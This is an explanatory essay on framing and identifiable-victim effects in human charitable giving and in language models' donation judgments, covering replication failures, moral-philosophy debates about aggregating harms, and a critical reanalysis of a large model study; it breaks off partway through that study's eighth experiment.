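# Framing and Vividness Effects in Language Models' Judgments of Harm to People

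## The human findings, and how language models are tested for them

Framing and vividness effects are changes in judgment caused by the wording of a case rather than its facts. The standard example comes from charity appeals. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, gave people who had just earned five dollars one of two letters for the same charity. One letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, and included her photograph. The other gave figures: food shortages in Malawi affect more than three million children, and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia need food immediately. People who read about Rokia donated $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures donated $1.17.

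In a 1968 essay on what a society will spend to prevent deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling remarked on the contrast between how people respond to one identified person in danger and how they respond to statistical deaths. Psychologists have since documented several related effects. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, including fundraising letters, war reporting and many papers on the psychology of giving. To test whether the models' judgments of harm shift with wording as people's do, researchers have mostly run the old human experiments on the models. The results are hard to interpret without knowing the original studies, some of which have not held up well.

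### One named child

The Rokia experiment took place in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university. An experimenter paid 121 people five one-dollar bills each for a survey about technology, then handed them an envelope and a letter inviting them to give any part of the money to Save the Children. They decided in private how much to give. The difference in donations between the two letters is called the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more help to a specific, described person than to unnamed or statistical victims in the same need.

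Half of the participants first read a short lesson about this tendency. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged at $1.26, so people became consistent by giving less. A later experiment in the same paper found a similar result without a lesson. When the letter about Rokia also contained the statistics, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last experiment, some participants solved arithmetic problems beforehand while others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". Arithmetic lowered gifts to Rokia but had no effect on gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation reduces the sympathy people already feel but cannot create it. This account fits poorly with a result from the first experiment, in which participants' ratings of how upset and touched they felt did not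 differ reliably between the letters.

The two letters also differ in too many ways. Rokia's has a name, a photograph, a different country and a promise that the money will go to her. Any of these could raise donations, and so could vividness, meaning concrete, emotional or sensory detail apart from how many people suffer and how badly. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to remove these differences. In their laboratory game, students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with an anonymous student who had lost one. Some drew the recipient's number, which revealed nothing about the person, before deciding how much to share, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. In a field version with letters from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, donors gave $2.93 when the letter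 said the charity had already chosen a family for the new house, and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. Neither letter revealed which family.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identifying victims increases donations to groups as well as to individuals. In the first of their three experiments, 247 students at the Hebrew University read about either one or eight sick children who needed a drug to survive. The drug cost a total of 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both versions. Pledges for the single child averaged 84 shekels when students saw the child's age, name and picture, and 47 when they did not. The same details did not increase pledges for the eight children, which averaged 43 shekels with them and 44 without. A name without a picture did not reliably increase pledges, even for the single child.

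Their third experiment used real money. Seventy-eight students, each paid ten shekels, gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight identified children. They also reported more distress over the single child, though no more sympathy.

In these experiments each participant saw only one version, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, participants see the cases side by side. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), when Kogut and Ritov let people give to one child, to the group or to both, the preference for the single child disappeared and average giving fell.

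### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Even without names and pictures, the students in Jerusalem pledged about as much for one child as for eight. This is an example of scope insensitivity, in which concern or willingness to help rises too little or not at all as the number of victims rises. The study usually cited for it is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

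Summaries tend to omit that the questionnaire also gave each number as a share of the bird population, and that every share was tiny, from "much less than 1%" to about 2%. This was a flaw because a respondent who went by the share had little reason to offer more when the number was larger.

Psychophysical numbing is the shrinking value that people place on each further life as the number of lives at stake grows. Research on it examines how the share of lives saved affects people's judgments. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) had participants judge aid that would save 4,500 refugees from disease. The refugees' camp held 11,000 people for some participants and 250,000 for others. Participants valued the aid more when the camp was small, although it saved the same number of lives. In another of their studies, participants stated how many lives a medical institute would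 have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease in question killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000.

The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with the strength of a stimulus. A candle is obvious in a dark room and barely noticeable in a bright one. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt badness of *N* deaths grows as the square root of *N*. Cutting the possible deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 then lowers the badness from about 105 to 81, a gain of 24. Cutting them from 250,000 to 245,500 lowers it from 500 to about 495.5, a gain of 4.5. The same 4,500 people count for about five times as much in the smaller camp. Any curve that flattens as *N* grows gives a similar result, and on such a curve 10,000 deaths also feel less than ten times as bad as 1,000.

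### The disease problem

In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman kept the number of victims constant. They asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 participants, 72% chose the certain option.

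Another 155 people read the same problem with the outcomes written as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, though "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same result when 600 lives are at stake. A change in judgment caused by rewording a case without changing its facts is called a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by saying that people generally avoid gambles when outcomes look like gains and accept them when outcomes look like losses.

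### Cohen's d

Dollars, shekels and seven-point scales do not compare directly, so researchers convert their results to a common measure. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the individual answers:

*d* = (average in condition A − average in condition B) / standard deviation

In Small and Loewenstein's sharing game, the two groups averaged $3.42 and $2.12, a difference of $1.30. The standard deviations were $2.51 and $1.79, which pool to about $2.19. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation gives a *d* of about 0.59. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for the Habitat for Humanity experiment.

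By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A more intuitive measure is how often a random person from the higher-scoring condition outscores a random person from the other. If answers follow a bell curve, this happens half the time when *d* is zero, about 53% of the time at 0.1, about 66% at 0.59, and about 71% at 0.8. The two conditions therefore overlap considerably even when the effect is large.

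### How the human findings have held up

In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. Their final sample was 1,835 American online workers, compared with 112 students in the original. Participants read about one sick child or a group of sick children and imagined donating from a $5 payment. On average, they offered $2.75 to a single identified child, $2.85 to a single unidentified child, $2.72 to an identified group and $2.70 to an unidentified group. The replicators calculated that identifying a single child had an effect of *d* = 0.62 in the original study and *d* = −0.05 in theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13.

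Majumder and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their replication. Kogut and Ritov supplied the photographs but warned that they were distorted and advised against using them. Majumder and colleagues used them anyway to stay close to the original study. A poor picture could matter a good deal, because the effect in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment depended on the picture.

The pictures are a less plausible explanation for the other failures. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated two of the Rokia experiments, again with hypothetical donations, and found no effect. The entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists theirs as the only recorded attempt, and reports that identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3%.

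Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, a large test of the effect on language models, takes 0.10 as the human figure for a single identified victim and puts the figure for identified groups near zero. Even this small average may be too high. Majumder and colleagues point out that the three largest studies in the pool, including one with 12,802 participants, found effects close to zero. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the pool with a method that corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones, and the correlation fell to 0.002. On their analysis, the data were about 15 times more probable if the effect does not exist than if it does.

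More recent experiments tend to point the same way. In two studies reported in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart and colleagues (2018) found that appeals about one victim and appeals about many did equally well. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche and colleagues (2024) found that pictures and personal details made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. One of their studies found a reliable effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. Some of the original researchers have also obtained weaker results since. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) asked Italian students about survivors of an earthquake. They found that 60% would donate to a named young man and 49% to unnamed survivors, a difference well within chance. They did find that a victim's distance from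 the donor reduced giving only when the victim was unidentified.

Online workers spending imaginary money probably do respond to some experimental manipulations. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, used the same kind of sample and reproduced several other biases in giving, including a preference for helping one's own group (*d* = 0.52). Majumder's participants also offered less to children with Russian names than to children introduced as American.

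The hypothetical money is a more serious objection, because the Rokia experiments and Kogut and Ritov's third experiment used cash. But the effect has not held up with real donations either. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a working paper from VU Amsterdam that reviews which fundraising findings replicate. It found that the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments as well as in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the result. The early experiments probably overstated the effect greatly, and the average effect in people is probably somewhere between very small and nothing. It may still appear under particular conditions, such as when an appeal shows a photograph of a single child in poverty.

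A claim that a model shows the effect "more strongly than people" therefore depends heavily on which human figure is used for comparison. Models also only ever spend imaginary money, and the large human replications found no effect when the money was imaginary.

The disease problem has replicated well. Klein and colleagues (2014) ran it in 36 samples for the first Many Labs project, a joint effort to repeat classic experiments, and found an effect of about *d* = 0.6, roughly half the original size. Numbing is less settled. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues reran the first two studies of the 1997 paper in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and Majumder and colleagues cite that rerun as a reason for caution about the original.

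There is better evidence that people are insensitive to the number of victims than that they help one victim more than several. Majumder and colleagues list recent studies in which three adults drew more help than one, and in which eight children drew more compassion than one. Maier and colleagues suggested that their own participants were insensitive to how many people needed help, rather than more inclined to help a single child.

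### Putting the same questions to a model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. If a researcher types in Rokia's letter followed by "I decided to donate", a base model will supply a plausible amount that reflects what people write after such letters.

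Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of requests with good answers, and often on human ratings of its own answers, which makes the kinds of responses raters liked more probable. The preferences of both the company and the raters shape the model at this stage. Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version to see how tuning changes its judgments. Raiyan did this with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, but warned that such pairs can also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

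Step-by-step reasoning is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Some models produce it when the prompt asks for it ("think step by step"), and others, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce it by default because their developers trained them to. The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can change the answer. Raiyan treats it as a counterpart to deliberation in people. The obvious precedent is the arithmetic task in the Rokia experiments, but the parallel is loose, because those participants calculated how far an object travels in 360 seconds before they read the charity letter, while the model reasons about the donation itself.

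Researchers can ask a model for a rating (such as how wrong an act is from 1 to 7), a choice between two options (as in the disease problem), or a donation. In Raiyan's experiments, the model is told to act as an evaluator for a philanthropic organisation and allocate a hypothetical $5 in whole dollars. It then gives ratings from 1 to 7 on words such as "distressed" and "compassionate". The amounts match those in the Rokia experiment, but the participants in Pennsylvania were giving away their own pay. Some models allocate the full $5 whatever the letter contains, so their donations can't show a difference between letters, and Raiyan reports those models separately.

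A single answer from a model is weak evidence, because the program usually picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation. In the usual set-up nothing carries over between conversations, which makes separate evaluation easy. Researchers can show the same model Rokia in one conversation and the statistics in another without the first affecting the second, which isn't possible with a human participant. However, the classic materials are famous. The disease problem is in many textbooks, and a model may reproduce the well-known answer, or the well-known correction, from its training text.

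Repeated sampling also changes the meaning of *d*, because the spread comes from randomness in one model's output, which can be very small, rather than from differences between people. Suppose a model allocates $3 in 90 of 100 conversations about the statistics and $4 in the other ten, while in conversations about Rokia it allocates each amount half the time. The averages differ by 40 cents and the spread is about 41 cents, so *d* is close to 1, a large effect by the usual convention. Gifts in the human Rokia experiment had a spread of nearly two dollars, so the same 40-cent difference would give a *d* of about 0.2. When a paper reports a large *d* for one model, readers need the averages in dollars or scale points to tell whether the model's judgment changed a lot or its answers varied little.

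## Which differences between two descriptions should change a judgment

A large *d* means that an answer moved when the description changed. Whether it should have moved depends on what the change was.

Invariance means giving the same judgment to two descriptions that have no morally relevant difference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the basic rules of rational choice by their appeal and put invariance first, as the one every theorist accepted. They counted two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they are. In one example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Of those given survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44%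 of those given mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

Responsiveness means changing the judgment in the right direction when the number of people harmed or the seriousness of the harm changes. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) ask whether a language model's answers are responsive in this sense and also ignore what should not matter. They borrow both rules from economists who survey people about goods that have no market price.

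In symbols, let *J(d)* be the judgment of a description *d*, and *F(d)* the morally relevant facts that *d* conveys:

- Invariance: if *F(d₁)* = *F(d₂)*, then *J(d₁)* = *J(d₂)*.
- Responsiveness: if *F(d₂)* differs from *F(d₁)* only in that more people suffer the harm, or the same people suffer a worse one, then *J(d₂)* > *J(d₁)*.

For a language model, *J* is an average over repeated conversations.

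A judge can follow either rule while breaking the other. If a judge rates the urgency of every disaster at 70 out of 100, rewording a description won't change the rating, but neither will another thousand deaths. A second judge gives one point for every ten deaths and adds 20 points if the text contains the word "die". This judge's ratings rise with the death toll, but that one word raises them as much as 200 more deaths would.

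The first kind of failure is a concern in tests of models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat. They then measured how similar each case's lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The distractions often changed the length of a list but had little effect on its content. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly invariant. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, because such a model's lists would also match across unrelated cases.

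A model can also list the right features and still reach an unstable verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw et al., 2026) reports that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios.

### One flood, four changes

Suppose a river has cut off a town of 1,000 people, and 50 of them will drown tonight unless rescue boats arrive. A judge rates from 0 to 100 how urgent it is to send the boats. Someone then changes the description.

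A **pure rewording** should not change the rating, because the facts stay the same. For example, the new text might say that without boats, 950 of the 1,000 people will survive the night, rather than that 50 will die. The main defense of a judge whose rating changes is that the facts are not the same. A reader might take "950 will survive" to mean "at least 950", for instance, so a careful experimenter would write "exactly 950". Describing one outcome first as the result of acting and then as the result of not acting is also a pure rewording, but only for someone who thinks that difference has no moral weight.

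**Details unrelated to the harm** should not change the rating. For example, a description might add that the town hall has a green door, or that one of the 50 victims is a woman named Marta. The door has no bearing on the harm, and readers already know that the victims have names.

A change meant to be irrelevant can easily affect how much danger someone is in. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly changes exactly one trivial detail, such as the weather, the decor or the time of day, and never touches relationships, intentions or outcomes. In a flood, though, rain means that the water is still rising, and darkness makes a rescue harder. Vivid details can also matter to the judgment. A judge should ignore the color of Marta's red coat but not the water at her chin, which shows how much danger she is in.

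A judgment may change when a description adds relevant information. Suppose a description of a flood adds that Marta is eight years old, that her roof will hold until morning, and that the charity will spend this donation on the boat that goes to her street. A judge may respond to any of these details, and one who ignored them all would be a poor adviser. Her case is less urgent because the roof will hold. How the charity will spend the donation bears on how much to give, but not on how bad the flood is. Her age matters on some moral views and not on others. Identifying a victim usually adds information of this kind, which is why Small and Loewenstein gave their participants no personal details about the recipient.

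A harm rating should change when the described harm changes. It should rise if 500 people will drown instead of 50, and fall if the 50 face flooded cellars instead of death.

Sorting changes this way requires taking a position in moral philosophy, because someone has to decide what goes into *F(d)*. A philosopher who thinks numbers have no moral significance could treat the change from 50 to 500 as another irrelevant detail.

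### Whether numbers should count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked for whom they are worse. The five deaths are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and none of the five stands to lose more than he does. Taurek did not accept that one outcome could be worse without being worse for someone. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin, giving each an even chance of survival, and he would do the same with fifty people against one.

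He also argued that if the drug were David's, David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. So if the drug is mine and David is my friend, I may give it to him. But my liking David could hardly cancel a real duty to save the five, so I never had such a duty.

Someone's judgment can stay the same as the number of people harmed grows because they attend closely to each individual, as Taurek did. If five objects were in one burning room and one in another, he would save the five, because their values to him add up. But people matter to him because of what their losses mean to them, and no one suffers the sum of those losses.

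Taurek also confined his argument to choices in which helping one group means abandoning another. The flood rating involves no such choice, and nothing he wrote implies that 500 drowning people need no more boats than 50. He allowed that a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail towards the larger of two stranded groups, because the islanders who paid for the ship could have agreed to that policy before any of them knew which group they would be in. He was more doubtful about such a duty when the ship is sent out of kindness to a neighbouring island, and a charity's spending is closer to that case.

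Parfit (1978) replied to these arguments in *Innumerate Ethics*. He argued that David is permitted to save *himself*, and that this permission does not pass to a stranger who holds the drug. If it did, we would be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted that conclusion, but Parfit thought that almost nobody else would. Parfit also thought that five deaths could be the worse outcome even if David may prefer it, since morality need not demand so large a sacrifice of him.

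Parfit argued that suffering can be added up across people just as it can within one life. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, and "more" means the same thing in both cases. Parfit thought it arbitrary to require that a single person feel the whole sum. We could just as well require that the person feel it all at a single moment, and then a long pain would be no worse than a short one. He concluded that the appeal to equality, which had been used against adding up losses, supports it: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

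That last line skips a step, because tossing a coin also treats everyone equally. Giving people equal weight justifies saving the five only with a further premise, such as that an extra person on one side should decide which side to save. *Don't Count on Taurek* instead argues that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but allows that fairness can still favour a coin toss when the groups are nearly equal, as with 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001.

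T. M. Scanlon's contractualism falls between Taurek's and Parfit's views. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) summarises it as the view that an act is right if we can justify it to each person under a principle that no individual could reasonably reject on their own behalf. No individual suffers the total harm, so nobody can reject a principle because of it. Suppose we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many headaches there are, because no one with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

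When the harms are equal, this reasoning produces a tie, because David's complaint is as strong as that of any one of the five. Scanlon broke the tie in favour of the larger group. He argued that one person on each side balances the other, and that if adding a second person to one side made no difference, that person could object that their life counted for nothing.

Many philosophers now prefer a compromise that Francis (2024) calls partial aggregation in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. On this view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

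### Whether an identified person may count for more

*Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) begins with duties we owe to particular people. If I ignore your SOS, I do wrong, and I also wrong you. It is harder to say whom a town wrongs if it skips its flood defences and a few more people drown over the next century, because there may be no particular person whom the defences would have saved. Someone who thinks wronging a person is worse than merely doing wrong has a reason to put identified people first.

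Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, reached a similar priority by way of risk. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child lives, with one paralysed leg |
| Risky | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| Selective | 999,000 children live in full health; 1,000 children, known in advance, die |

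We expect about 1,000 children to die under either the risky or the selective vaccine, but Frick ranks the risky vaccine first, the paralysing one second and the selective one last. He considers one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, which is better than the 8 from the paralysing vaccine. We can therefore tell each of the million children that we did what was best for them on the evidence we had. We could not say this to the 1,000 children who are certain to die under the selective vaccine. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) defends the related rule that if it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, it is fine to act in everybody's expected interests.

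Rüger objects with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones and permanently injure the people in them, lowering each of their lives from 10 points to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of every kind spare Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, and not even the hostages know who is where. For each hostage, the shot at the weak box then carries a 1 in 26 chance of losing 10 points, an expected loss of about 0.38. The shots at the strong boxes carry a 25 in 26 chance of losing half a point, an expected loss of about 0.48. On Frick's reasoning, we should now let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should mean that this person dies.

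Francis makes the same point with larger numbers. In this example, we can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so if we compare people one at a time, Ted has by far the strongest claim and we should save him. Francis considers that conclusion plainly false. Frick agrees that we should save the 800. He treats individual claims as one part of morality, alongside reasons to promote people's well-being.

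The opposite approach, which looks at how badly the worst-off person will actually fare, would have us paralyse a million children rather than give them the risky vaccine, because that vaccine is almost certain to kill someone. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both approaches inadequate and proposes weighing the harms that occur as well as the risks people live under.

None of this does much to defend the donors who gave more to Rokia. For Frick, it matters whether the danger falls on particular people or is spread thinly over many. The three million hungry children in Malawi were particular people who were already hungry, even though the letter didn't name them. Frick's view fits the Habitat for Humanity letters better. A family that the charity has already chosen would get a house, while each family on a list would get only a chance of one. A donor who gives more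 in the first case may be following a respectable, if disputed, moral view.

### Worse, proportionally worse, and worth more money

Experiments on numbers of victims tend to conflate three claims that need not all be true together: that more harm is worse, that it is worse in proportion to the number of victims, and that people should give more when more people are in need.

The claim that 500 drownings are worse than 50 is weaker than the claim that they are ten times as bad. Someone whose concern grows with the square root of the number of drownings accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

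Such a curve is not obviously a mistake, but it can give different totals for the same deaths depending on how they are grouped. Suppose 100 people drown, 50 on each bank of the river. The badness is √100 = 10 if the judge counts one flood, but √50 + √50, or about 14.1, if the judge counts two. Unless the judge has a principled way to say where one disaster ends and the next begins, the total depends on how someone has divided up the report, which is a failure of invariance.

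The disease problem has the same structure. Suppose a judge values lives saved by their square root. Saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the judge takes the certain option. If the judge counts deaths by their square root instead, 400 certain deaths have a badness of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a badness of about 16.3, so the judge gambles. A judge who always counted deaths would gamble under both wordings and would be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people switch because their valuations both curve and are applied without first translating the problem into one standard form.

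The claim about giving depends on what the money buys. If $5 feeds one child for a month whether a thousand children are hungry or a million, a donor who gives $5 in both cases may not be making a mistake. Kogut and Ritov's students are harder to excuse, because the drug cost the same in total for one child as for eight. Each shekel given to the group therefore helped eight times as many children, yet the students pledged no more. When donations don't rise with the number of people in need, the result means little unless we know what the appeal said the money would do.

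Alexander and Kling make the standard stricter by casting the model as an adviser to a household. A survey respondent who offers less for a larger benefit may just have limited attention, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made an error. Their rule still requires only that the larger benefit be worth *at least* as much, so advice to pay the same amount for both passes.

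### What counts as an error on almost any view

The argument that pure rewording should not change a judgment hardly depends on this dispute. Taurek, Parfit, Scanlon and Frick disagree about which losses matter and whether they add up, but nobody's loss changes when "50 will drown" becomes "950 will survive". The only real defence for judging those sentences differently is having read them as stating different facts.

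Consistently choosing one child over eight, when all nine are equally needy and described in equal detail, is nearly as hard to defend. Parfit and Scanlon would save the eight. Even Taurek would toss a coin, which would favor the single child only about half the time.

A critic who calls flat concern an error has to show that the question was about how bad the harm is, not how much to give, and then has to answer Taurek. If concern rises but levels off, the critic also has to argue that the five-hundredth death is as bad as the first. Parfit's remark that each counts for one is a natural place to start that argument, though the example of the flood on two riverbanks probably supports it more strongly than the remark alone.

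## One named victim against many unnamed ones

The largest test of the identifiable victim effect in language models is Raiyan's, with 51,955 usable answers from 16 models. In most of the ten experiments, Raiyan tells the model that it has just earned a hypothetical $5 by completing a survey and may give any part of it to Save the Children. The model therefore plays a donor giving away earnings rather than a charity's evaluator. Raiyan ran the prompts three times at a temperature of zero, which leaves almost no randomness, and ten times at 0.7.

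Experiments 1, 8, 9 and 10 deal with who the victim is and how much the text reveals about them. The others vary the number of victims or test ways to strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Rokia again

Experiment 1 reuses the two Rokia letters almost word for word. Raiyan added four more named children and four paraphrases of the statistics, so each condition has five texts. Across all models, named children received $4.06 on average and statistical victims received $3.79, a difference of *d* = 0.223. Raiyan describes this effect as about twice the human figure of 0.10.

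| Model | Named child | Statistics | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | +$0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
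| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
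| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Almost no model behaves like the average. The model with the *d* closest to the average is Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model that gave $5 almost every time. In the paper's tests, eight models reliably gave more to the named child, and two, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2, reliably gave more to the statistical victims. Llama 3 8B Base often failed to answer in the required format, and Raiyan advises against drawing conclusions from its result.

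The plain average of the sixteen *d* values is about 0.37. The pooled *d* is lower because it divides by the spread of all the answers, and much of that spread comes from some models giving more than others.

The dollar column is often more informative than *d*. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the statistical victims by only five cents, although its *d* of −0.30 suggests a modest preference. Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B Base favoured the named child by nearly the same amount, 89 and 86 cents, but Qwen3's *d* is about twice as large because its answers varied less.

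Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 whatever the letter contained. Raiyan reran the analysis without them, and the pooled *d* rose to 0.265. The rerun still included three models that gave $5 to every named child and less to the statistical victims, so these models' preference for named children could be larger than the table shows.

### Five letters against five letters

An appendix splits the results by temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Two of the most extreme models favored named children at one temperature and statistical victims at the other. GPT-5.2 gave named children 40 cents more than statistical victims at zero and a dollar less at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave them 40 cents less at zero and $2.20 more at 0.7. Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2's training may have combined competing aims, helpfulness and utilitarian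 fairness, and that temperature affects which one prevails.

A more mundane explanation is that each figure rests on very little data. At 0.7, thirteen models have a full set of answers, and all 26 of their averages are exact multiples of 20 cents. With five texts and whole-dollar answers, this is what happens if a model gives the same answer to a given text on every run. The ten runs would then add almost nothing, and the experiment would compare five letters with five other letters. Grok 4's averages at that setting, $4.20 and $3.80, come to $21 for the five children and $19 for the five sets of statistics, a $2 difference that a single letter could account for.

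The corresponding totals for GPT-OSS-120B are $25 and $14, which is harder to dismiss. Even so, it is odd that this model gave some children less than $5 at temperature zero but gave every child $5 at 0.7, since moderate randomness should leave the most likely answer common. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how to run such tests, found that temperatures between 0 and 1 did not affect how consistently four models made choices about money.

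Raiyan says the analysis treats repeated runs as replicates, not as independent observations. But the *p*-values for single models only make sense if each run counts as an independent observation. Grok 4's *p* of 0.021, for example, requires more than a hundred independent answers.

The headline average of $4.06 doesn't match the appendix, which gives $3.62 against $3.32 at temperature zero and $3.52 against $3.40 at 0.7. No mixture of those figures can produce $4.06. The pooled *p*-value of 0.000002 also fits about 1,800 answers, not the 3,726 the paper reports, so the headline seems to use roughly half of the data. Over all 3,726 answers, the gap is about 17 cents, a *d* of about 0.13, which is close to the human figure of 0.10 rather than double it.

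Models such as Llama 3 70B Instruct still showed large differences and favoured named children at both settings. But the letters also give a model a reason to favour them that is unrelated to names. Rokia's letter promises that the gift will change her life for the better, and it mentions food, education and basic medical care. The statistical letter lists shortages and doesn't describe what a gift would achieve. The introduction to both says only that donations will go towards relieving the food crisis. A careful adviser might give more where the text promises more, and Experiment 1 can't separate that response from sympathy for a named girl.

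### One child or eight

Experiment 8 makes a fairer comparison, because both versions describe children at a medical centre whose lives are in danger. The text describes either one child or eight, at one of four levels of detail: no personal details, an age, an age and a name, or a full portrait. In the single-child portrait, Rokia has large brown eyes and two small braids, used to help her mother carry water from the well, and now weighs only 28 pounds. The group portrait describes each of the eight children briefly.

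Without personal details, models gave an average of $3.33 to the single child and $3.13 to the group of eight. With full portraits, they gave $3.598 and $3.594. Portraits added 26 cents for the single child and 46 cents for the group. Kogut and Ritov's students, by contrast, responded to personal details only when there was a single child.

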